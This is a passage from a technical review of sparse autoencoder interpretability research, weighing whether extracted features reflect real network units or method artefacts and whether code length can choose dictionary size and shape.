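The main reply to these criticisms is Voita and Titov's finding that real tags had a shorter code than random ones under all ten probes they tried. If the choice of probe mattered as much as the critics claim, one might expect at least one of the ten to give a different result.

However, all ten probes had at least one hidden layer. The XOR example depends on the difference between probes with and without a hidden layer, so this test could not have detected that kind of disagreement.

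The comparison between real and random tags was also easy. At layer 0, where Voita and Titov displayed the ten results together, the shortest code for random tags was more than 50% longer than the longest code for real ones (own calculation). A ranking with such a wide margin can hold even when the probe changes substantially. Many comparisons that matter to researchers are closer. The code for ELMo's second layer was only 21% longer than the code for its first, while changing the probe altered the length of the code for random tags at layer 0 by up to 32% (own calculation). The code for real tags varied by less than 3% across the same probes, so the ranking of the two layers may well be stable too, but the layer-0 comparison does not establish this.

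The ten settings do support the narrower claim that, within one broad kind of network, researchers using code length can choose the width and depth with little risk of confusing arbitrary tags with real ones. They could not do this using accuracy. This answers the complaint that every probe needs its own careful tuning, but it does not show that code length is independent of the probe. A stronger test would need different kinds of probe, several dataset sizes and pairs of representations with similar code lengths.

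A code length is not arbitrary just because it depends on the probe. A linear probe provably extracts no information about $y$ from the two bits $(x_1,x_2)$, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. Reporting this result as "the layer does not represent $y$" is a mistake because it omits that the probe was linear.

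## The case that extracted features are products of the method

An SAE's list of features may depend as much on the encoder's design, the random seed or the training text as on the network. In that case, a short code would show only that the SAE fits the activations.

### What each encoder can isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE encoder assumes a particular geometry of concepts and misses concepts that don't fit it. Its argument concerns a feature's receptive field, the set of activations on which the feature is active. A feature stands for a single concept only if its receptive field contains that concept's activations and no others. The encoder's formula limits the possible shapes of receptive fields, and therefore the concepts that a feature can isolate.

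In the basic SAE, the ReLU SAE, feature $i$ is active when $u_i \cdot h + b_i > 0$, where $u_i$ is the feature's encoder vector. Its receptive field is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary. The JumpReLU SAE also learns a threshold for each feature, but its receptive fields have the same shape. Both SAEs can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all other concepts.

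A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores for each input and sets the rest to zero. If we ignore the biases, doubling the length of an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. TopK receptive fields are therefore wedges that widen away from the origin, and they can isolate concepts that differ in direction. But TopK allows the same number of features on every input, so it suits only concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

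For example, suppose a layer with two dimensions produces four activations, one for each of four concepts: $p = (3,0)$, $q = (1,1)$, $r = (0,3)$ and $s = (-3,-3)$. Since

$$q = \tfrac49\,p + \tfrac49\,r + \tfrac19\,s,$$

the score that a ReLU feature gives to $q$ is the same weighted average of its scores for $p$, $r$ and $s$. If the score for $q$ is positive, at least one of the others is too, so no ReLU feature can be active on $q$ alone. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ can separate all four concepts if it has a feature of length 1 pointing at each. On $q$, the correct feature scores 1.41 and the next highest score is 1. On $p$, the correct feature scores 3 and the next highest score is 2.12 (own calculation).

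Hindupur and colleagues found both kinds of failure in synthetic data. They scored features by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a feature is active on exactly the right inputs. In a two-dimensional dataset, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK features did only moderately well on both. Another dataset had five clusters, each with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK error on a cluster fell below 20% of its variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features on clusters with more dimensions.

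They then built SpaDE, an SAE with a different assumption, which activates features according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned reference points. In the two-dimensional test, its best features scored 1 on both clusters. On DINOv2, a vision model, it had the most class-specific features for ten classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie some distance apart, and it split one of the synthetic clusters in two.

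The synthetic tests show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are in language models, because Hindupur and colleagues designed the clusters to violate the encoders' assumptions. The vision test depends on class labels that people chose, and DINOv2 may not use those classes as units. However, earlier work that Hindupur and colleagues cite found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which gives some independent reason to expect shapes that don't fit the encoders' assumptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that a dictionary can represent such a curve with either a group of directions whose combinations cover the whole plane or a set of landmark points along the curve. The same circle would then appear as a few broad features or as many local ones, depending on the type of SAE.

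Code length cannot correct for this if every candidate has the same kind of encoder. In the MNIST experiment that found pen strokes, all the candidates were BatchTopK SAEs. Researchers could also compare encoder types by code length, but the encoder that suits most of the activations would have the shortest code, because a rare concept with an unusual shape would barely affect the total.

### Same data, different seeds

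Training can give different dictionaries even with the encoder fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

An SAE's features have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

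Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained with different seeds on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. Even with nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The shared features are not coincidences, because two random directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, far below 0.7 (own calculation). Some unshared features are interpretable. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict the feature's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A single training run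 therefore misses interpretable patterns that another run finds.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses. Dennett's criterion would allow both dictionaries to describe real patterns. The result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single set of units, and the problem gets worse with wider dictionaries, which shared fewer features. Allowing more active features also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

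Disagreement between seeds is stronger evidence against real units than agreement is for them. In the layer with cats and dogs, every seed might produce the feature "animal, except dogs", because the same sparsity penalty rewards it. Changing the seed can reveal features that depend on initialisation, but it doesn't test the encoder's assumptions, which every run shares.

### Making features repeatable

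Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on consistency too early. They measure it by the average similarity of paired decoder vectors. For dictionaries with $n$ features $a_i$ and $a'_j$, the score is

$$\frac1n\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|},$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, scored 0.80.

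This contradicts the 42% less directly than it seems to, because the 0.80 is an average similarity rather than a share of features, and it leaves out the encoder. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as wide, took activations from a different part of the model, and tried many settings, keeping those with the highest agreement between runs. When they compared two runs, 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58 (own calculation). A language model rated the explanations of those pairs 8.3 out of 10 for likeness in meaning, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs, so the score tracks a likeness that matters to a person reading the features.

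The two studies also differ on which SAEs are most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the most consistent of the seven types they tried. Tuning each type for consistency may explain some of the difference, but neither study provides enough evidence to be sure.

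Song and colleagues explain the TopK result with a theorem about dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, they must be the same except for the order and scale of their features. The dataset in the theorem has $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples. For 16,384 features, this is about $10^{24}$ even if only three are active at a time (own calculation), whereas the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens and never reached zero error. The theorem shows that a large dictionary need not be ambiguous in principle, but it doesn't guarantee the experimental result of 0.80.

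In their simulations, an SAE with 160 features to represent 80 planted ones matched the planted features well in each run, yet the agreement score between runs was only 0.77. With spare features, different runs learned different near-copies of the same planted feature. Low agreement therefore doesn't always mean that the SAEs found nothing real.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a stable dictionary is not enough, because two encoders may still use it differently. Their proof constructs a dictionary in which this always happens. It contains vectors such as

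$$e_1 = (1,0),\quad e_2 = (0,1),\quad g_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1),\quad g_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The activation $(1,1)$ equals $e_1 + e_2$ and also $0.745\,g_1 + 0.745\,g_2$ (own calculation). Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so this is another case of the choosing problem.

Nelson and colleagues prove that independently trained SAEs will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes under four conditions. Reconstruction error must be low. The features that occur on any two inputs, taken together, must be nearly perpendicular. The features must appear in enough different combinations, and their strengths must vary enough within each combination. When the researchers checked the proof with formal verification software, they found that their original condition on strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

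They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They first allowed negative coefficients, then penalised features that occur together without being nearly perpendicular, and finally gave the encoder several rounds of computation. The table shows results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. Overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs on an input divided by the number active in either.

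| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with the penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with the larger encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active features. Allowing negative coefficients raises that to about 31 (own calculation), although the dictionaries become only slightly more similar. The full model, with the larger encoder, was almost perfectly repeatable on the simpler of two synthetic datasets, with an overlap of 0.997. On both Pythia-160M and DINOv2, it had the lowest error but was the least repeatable of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

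Better design can thus reduce some seed dependence, but a good fit does not guarantee repeatability. Better design also does not answer Hindupur and colleagues' argument, because an SAE that allows negative coefficients and one that does not may each give repeatable features that differ from the other's.

### Would choosing by code length help?

None of these three studies chose its SAEs by code length, so they do not show whether doing so would make features more repeatable. There is reason to expect some benefit, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more active features and with wider dictionaries. Both add to code length, since each active feature must be encoded and a wider dictionary needs longer indices.

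Code length can also distinguish descriptions that error and L0 cannot. In the example with $e_1, e_2, g_1$ and $g_2$, suppose the coefficients on $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Describing the same activations with $g_1$ and $g_2$ requires coefficients with a standard deviation of 1.67. If both sets of coefficients are rounded equally finely, the error is the same, but the coefficients on $g_1$ and $g_2$ need about 1.5 more bits per input (own calculation). Two encoders chosen for short codes would therefore both use $e_1$ and $e_2$.

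But the least repeatable features are also the ones that code length constrains least. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features. A feature active 2.4 times per million tokens, with 32 equally likely strengths, adds about 0.00006 bits per token to the code (own calculation), so replacing it with a different rare feature would hardly change the total length.

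A direct test would be to train SAEs from several seeds at each width and sparsity, hold the error fixed, and check whether those chosen by code length agree with each other more than those chosen by L0 do.

### SAEs on untrained networks

A feature may reappear with every seed and still reflect nothing the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked for this by training TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions they randomised everything, and in another they kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word vector, so that even repeated words had nothing in common.

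Interpretability was scored automatically. A language model described a feature from examples of text that activate it, then, in a separate prompt, used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new text were the ones that activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction error and explained variance also did not separate trained from random networks in many settings.

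Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random networks. They used entropy to calculate how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. A wide spread alone is not a sign of quality, though, since the spread was also consistently high in the noise control.

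A short argument shows why a random network can look so well organised. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$. If the layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sparse sum with exactly the same coefficients. Ordinary text is already sparse, because any given word or topic is absent most of the time, so even random weights pass that structure on. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks with nonlinear layers may make their input sparser still. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

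Code length has the same weakness. The coefficients $z$ take the same number of bits before and after multiplication by $W$, and if $W$ is a rotation, the squared error of an approximate reconstruction is also unchanged (own calculation). A random rotation therefore leaves the rate and distortion of the best dictionary unchanged. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, the trained and random versions of a model had SAEs of equal width with 32 active features, so the upper bound on code length from *Interpretability as Compression* is the same for both. The trained network could score better only if its error were lower, and the errors were often similar.

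Earlier work had drawn the opposite conclusion. In a 2023 study, automatic interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and in a 2024 study, SAEs recovered far more chess structure from a trained network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input. Their result shows that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have found what a trained network has learned, though they stress that it does not show that SAEs miss it either.

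Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, they fixed every decoder vector at a random direction and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they fixed the encoder vectors. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder vectors could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

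The soft-frozen SAE scored within 0.03 of the fully trained one on automatic interpretability and on predicting a concept from a single feature, and it was slightly better at editing facts in the model's output. However, it is much less random than its name suggests. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point (own calculation), so training can still change it substantially.

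Results for the stricter baselines are more mixed. With a fully random decoder, single features predicted concepts as accurately as the trained SAE's features did (0.70 at an L0 of 225). Among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept. But the fact-editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

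Code length works better here than it does on untrained networks. At the same width and L0, the random decoder needs about as many bits as the trained one by the upper bound, but it leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained decoder. Comparing bits at a fixed error would therefore favour the trained decoder, whereas single-feature probing did not. A random decoder takes fewer bits to send because a seed is enough to reproduce it, but at 7 bits per number, sending the trained decoder adds only about 2.4 bits per token when spread over the 500 million training tokens (own calculation). Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

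### Decomposing weights instead of activations

These experiments lead to a more general objection. An SAE is trained only on activations, which depend on both the text and the network. It therefore cannot show whether two features are separate because the network handles them separately or because they seldom occur together in the text.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* responds with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, using a training objective based on description length. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the $k$ components that contributed most, and training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives nearly the same output as the full one. A penalty on the ranks of the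 active components favours simple components that occupy few layers.

This answers part of the objection. A component has to contribute to the network's computation, because removing the components that matter changes the output. An SAE trained on squared error, however, can learn a feature because it helps reconstruct variation that later layers ignore.

The decomposition still depends on the data. A layer that copies its two inputs to its two outputs has the identity as its weight matrix. It can be split into one component that copies the horizontal part of the input and one that copies the vertical part, or into two components that do the same for the two diagonals. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and every component has rank 1. If each input lies along the horizontal or vertical axis, the horizontal and vertical components give the shorter description, because only one of them is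 active at a time, whereas both diagonal components would be needed. If the inputs lie along the diagonals, the diagonal components give the shorter description (own calculation). The weights are the same in both cases, so only the inputs determine which components the method selects.

Researchers using parameter decomposition still choose the number of components, how many can be active, the strength of the rank penalty, how to estimate contributions and how to measure the closeness of two outputs. The components are tied more closely to the network's computation than an SAE's features are, but they still depend on these settings. They need the same tests as features, with new seeds, settings and data.

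## Whether code length settles the size and shape of a dictionary

If features are real units of a network, one dictionary width and one shape of feature should give a clearly shortest code for its activations, and both should stay the same when researchers change the training settings. If features are products of the method, the best width and shape should change with the settings or shorten the code too little to matter. The SAEs with the shortest code on MNIST learned pen strokes, which fits the first prediction, but they did not learn from a trained network's activations.

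### Splitting and absorption in language models

Wider SAEs often split a narrower SAE's feature into several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023). One SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes plain text.

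Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a spelling task. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, and checked which SAE features identified that letter. To detect a split, they trained a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into separate features for capital L and lowercase l. They consider such splits mostly harmless, since a person can easily find both halves.

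They also found a worse problem, which they call feature absorption. One SAE had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed off for the word "short". A feature for the word "short" came on instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but it was about five times as strong on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. Deleting the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but deleting it had no significant effect if Chanin and colleagues first removed the "S" direction from it. Someone who relied on the main feature to detect words beginning with S would miss "short" without any warning.

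Their toy model reproduces the problem with four perpendicular features. The first occurs on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. If all four occur independently, an SAE recovers them perfectly. If the second occurs only when the first does, the SAE learns a version of the first that switches off whenever the second is on, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

As with animals and birds, code length does not prevent absorption when each feature has its own code. The absorbed pair takes 1.01 bits per input, fewer than the 1.10 bits for the two intended features (own calculation).

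Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates it, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature clearly takes its place. The best sparsity level varied by layer and letter. First-letter features were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

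### Comparing small and large SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one and classed the feature as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. Adding a novel feature to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. Adding one with a close counterpart usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore replaced the counterparts with those features, which usually lowered L0.

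Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information altogether.

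Differences between training runs explain little of this gap, since 94% of features had a counterpart when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width. This test is looser than the one behind the 42% overlap between seeds, because it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a counterpart. The exact number of novel features depends on the similarity threshold, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 after examining how similarity related to the change in error.

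One way to test whether features are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. In one experiment, this "meta-SAE" was trained to rebuild each of 49,152 feature directions as a sparse sum of 2,304 more basic ones, using four on average. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

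The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so these parts do not fully account for the features of large SAEs.

Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty and give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The nine features add no information but have a lower L0.

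The nine combination features also have the shorter code. If all nine combinations are equally common and each feature is coded separately, the nine features take 4.5 bits per input and the six take 5.5 (own calculation). In the earlier two-feature model, keeping independent features separate gave the shorter code. That result does not carry over to this case because, although colour and shape are independent here too, the three colours exclude one another, and coding each feature separately wastes bits by ignoring this.

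### Code length at eight widths

Leask and colleagues did not calculate code lengths, but they report the L0 and error of all eight GPT-2 SAEs, which is enough for a rough estimate. The table assumes 7 bits per coefficient, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. Since the SAEs have different errors, the sender also has to correct each reconstruction until its error is 1.14, the error of the widest SAE. For activations with 768 dimensions, reducing an error of $m$ to 1.14 takes at most $384\log_2(m/1.14)$ bits on average over long sequences, by Shannon's formula.

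| Width | L0 | Error | Bits for features | Bits for correction | Total (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 482 | 1,066 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 695 | 369 | 1,064 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | 280 | 1,068 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 858 | 198 | 1,056 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | 137 | 1,041 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | 85 | 1,011 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | 33 | 991 |
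| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 0 | 1,035 |

The code is shortest at a width of 49,152, but the longest code in the table is only 8% longer, although the widths span a factor of 128. The position of the minimum is also uncertain, because the correction formula treats the remaining error as if it had no structure. This is probably least accurate for the narrow SAEs, which leave the most error, so a better code for their errors could move the minimum towards smaller widths. The table also has only one SAE per width, and all eight used the same sparsity penalty, whereas a proper search would try several penalties at each width.

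Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE widths and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used the best single feature of each SAE to classify text, the relation between width and accuracy varied across eight datasets. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Curved features and ever more directions

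A wider dictionary may also use its extra entries for one concept if that concept occupies a curve in activation space, like the circle of weekdays. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained basic SAEs on points around a circle. As the width increased, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, with a separate feature for each. The loss kept falling slowly until there were dozens of features for one concept.

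They treat the dictionary's width as a budget. Suppose concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that concept when the SAE gives it $n_i$ features. Training then amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A concept that is either on or off needs one feature, and extra features bring no benefit. If all concepts are like this, a wider dictionary keeps adding new concepts in order of frequency. For a curved concept, every extra feature can reduce the loss, which falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of features the concept has.

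Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and every concept is curved in this way. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts (own calculation). In one simulation where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

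Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a network's concepts. In other toy experiments, where the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra features. If real concepts vary in strength like this, tiling may not be a serious problem.

### Blocks instead of single directions

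If a concept has several dimensions, a dictionary could represent it with one unit that has several dimensions too. Thomas Fel, Mozes Jacobs and colleagues tested this idea in *Structuring Sparsity*. They replaced single directions with blocks of $b$ directions that switch on and off together. With $b = 1$, this is an ordinary SAE, except that its coefficients may be negative. The activation $h$ is approximated by a sum over the set $S$ of active blocks,

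$$\hat h = \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ holds their $b$ coefficients. The combined size of these coefficients indicates how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions indicate where on the curve or surface the activation lies.

Reconstruction error cannot determine the best value of $b$, just as it could not determine the best width, because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues therefore compared code lengths. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active at a time, a dataset of $N$ activations and an allowed error of $\delta$, the code has four terms:

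$$L_\delta(h) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(h-\hat h) + \frac{1}{N}L(D).$$

The first term, the support cost, is the number of bits needed to say which blocks are active. The others cover the coefficients, the remaining error and each activation's share of the dictionary. In the second and third terms, a number with variance $\sigma^2$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits. A number whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes two bits, and one whose variance is below the allowed error takes almost none. Fel and colleagues used a slightly smoothed version of this formula, partly because the best block size then varies less with $\delta$. Since the sender also describes the remaining error, all dictionaries reach the same accuracy and their code lengths are comparable.

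To choose the allowed error, they rounded the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more and more coarsely and passed them to probes trained on the original activations. Accuracy on image classification and segmentation barely fell until about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation could lose only about 10% before its accuracy fell below 95% of the original. The main comparison allows an error of 20%.

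A block saves bits because the sender names it once instead of naming each of its directions. Choosing 16 active blocks from 8,192 takes $\log_2\binom{8192}{16} \approx 164$ bits. If each block has three directions, the dictionary contains 24,576 directions and 48 are active. An ordinary SAE that can choose any 48 of 24,576 directions needs about 497 bits, or 333 more (own calculation). The extra bits let the SAE use any combination of directions rather than only fixed groups of three.

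### A shallow minimum that moves

Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, 96 for each of three designs. They tried block sizes from 1 to 32, four widths from 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8, 16, 32 or 64 active blocks, leaving out the largest combinations. The Grassmannian design keeps the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The vanilla design learns the encoder and decoder separately. The group lasso design uses a penalty to switch blocks off, instead of keeping a fixed number active.

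The code was shortest at a block size of 2 to 4 with the Grassmannian design and 1 to 3 with the vanilla design. For the Grassmannian design, the best size decreased as the dictionary widened. The group lasso design tolerated the largest blocks but left more error to encode. Fel and colleagues warn that these minima come from shallow curves on a coarse grid, and they consider only the direction of the effect reliable, not any particular block size.

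For the vanilla design, the best block size was sometimes 1, which is a single direction. This is an exception to the claim in their summary that all three designs describe activations more compactly than single directions do.

Each curve in the comparison keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so the first term, the code length of the support, is the same at every block size. The large saving in that term therefore does not explain where these minima fall. Along each curve, larger blocks leave less error to encode but need more coefficients and a larger dictionary. This tradeoff also helps explain why the best block size decreases with width, since a wide dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks.

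A second analysis suggests a natural size of about three or about ten, depending on how much a weak direction in a DINOv3 concept should count. Fel and colleagues report two measures of how many dimensions a block uses. The first, stable rank, is 1 if a block uses only one direction and $b$ if it uses all $b$ of its dimensions equally. On average it levelled off between 2 and 4, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. The second, effective rank, gives more weight to weaker directions. By that measure, 16-dimensional blocks in the Grassmannian and vanilla designs used about 60% to 66% of their dimensions, or roughly ten (own calculation).

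### Known shapes and curve detectors

Fel and colleagues tested blocks on artificial data with known structure. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four concepts. They then measured how much of each concept's variation its best-matching block could reconstruct. For comparison, they tested an ordinary TopK SAE, allowing it as many features per concept as the concept had dimensions. The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and the SAE scored about 0.53. The practical maximum was 0.99.

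Two other recent methods with multi-dimensional units scored 0.71 and 0.38. Changes that made them more like block dictionaries raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.88. The test shows that blocks work well when the data are sums of low-dimensional shapes, which is what the method assumes. Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best setting instead of the setting with the shortest code, so the test does not evaluate code length as a way to choose the block size.

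Fel and colleagues also examined the well-known curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers had found a group of neurons that each detect curves at particular orientations, and an SAE later found more detectors that filled the gaps. Fel and colleagues found that a single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's output traced a path made up mainly of waves repeating once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance.

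Any path can be written as a sum of waves, so they checked whether noise could have produced the second and third. They fed the same block an input with only the first wave plus an equal amount of random variation, and the second and third waves carried 0.04% each. The real pattern therefore comes from the network. This pattern also explains an older observation that some curve neurons respond the same way when a curve is turned by 180 degrees, since those neurons can read the second wave.

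Fel and colleagues conclude that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the SAE. This is more convincing for the SAE's features than for the network as a whole, because InceptionV1's own neurons also each respond to only part of the range of orientations. The experiment doesn't test whether later layers use the whole circle or only parts of it.

The case also shows the limits of a single best block size. Each wave needs two dimensions, so the first three need six (own calculation), twice what the analysis of DINOv3 would suggest for a typical concept. Fel and colleagues used 16-dimensional blocks both for the curve and for pretzels in the image generator SDXL, where moving within the block changed the generated pretzels. On DINOv3, they used three-dimensional blocks and found one that tracked the amount of sunlight on an object and another that tracked its shadow, whatever the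 object was.

A block does not always give a shorter code than many single directions. Suppose a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle. Four single directions, each covering a quarter of the circle, leave 19% of the variance unexplained, and identifying the right one takes 2 bits. By the study's formula, a two-dimensional block needs 2.4 bits to reach the same error. With 24 directions, the error falls to 0.6%, and the directions need 4.6 bits while the block needs 7.5 (own calculation). The block needs more bits because the formula assumes it must be able to describe any point in the plane, although the activations lie only on the circle. The directions take more storage than the block, but this adds very little over a large dataset.

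This advantage shrinks if the points also vary in distance from the centre, because each direction then needs a coefficient as well. The shorter codes for blocks on DINOv3 may therefore mean that its concepts spread out within their blocks, or that trained SAEs divide curves less efficiently than in this example. The preference for blocks may not hold for networks other than DINOv3, and Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language and video.

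### Nested and hierarchical dictionaries

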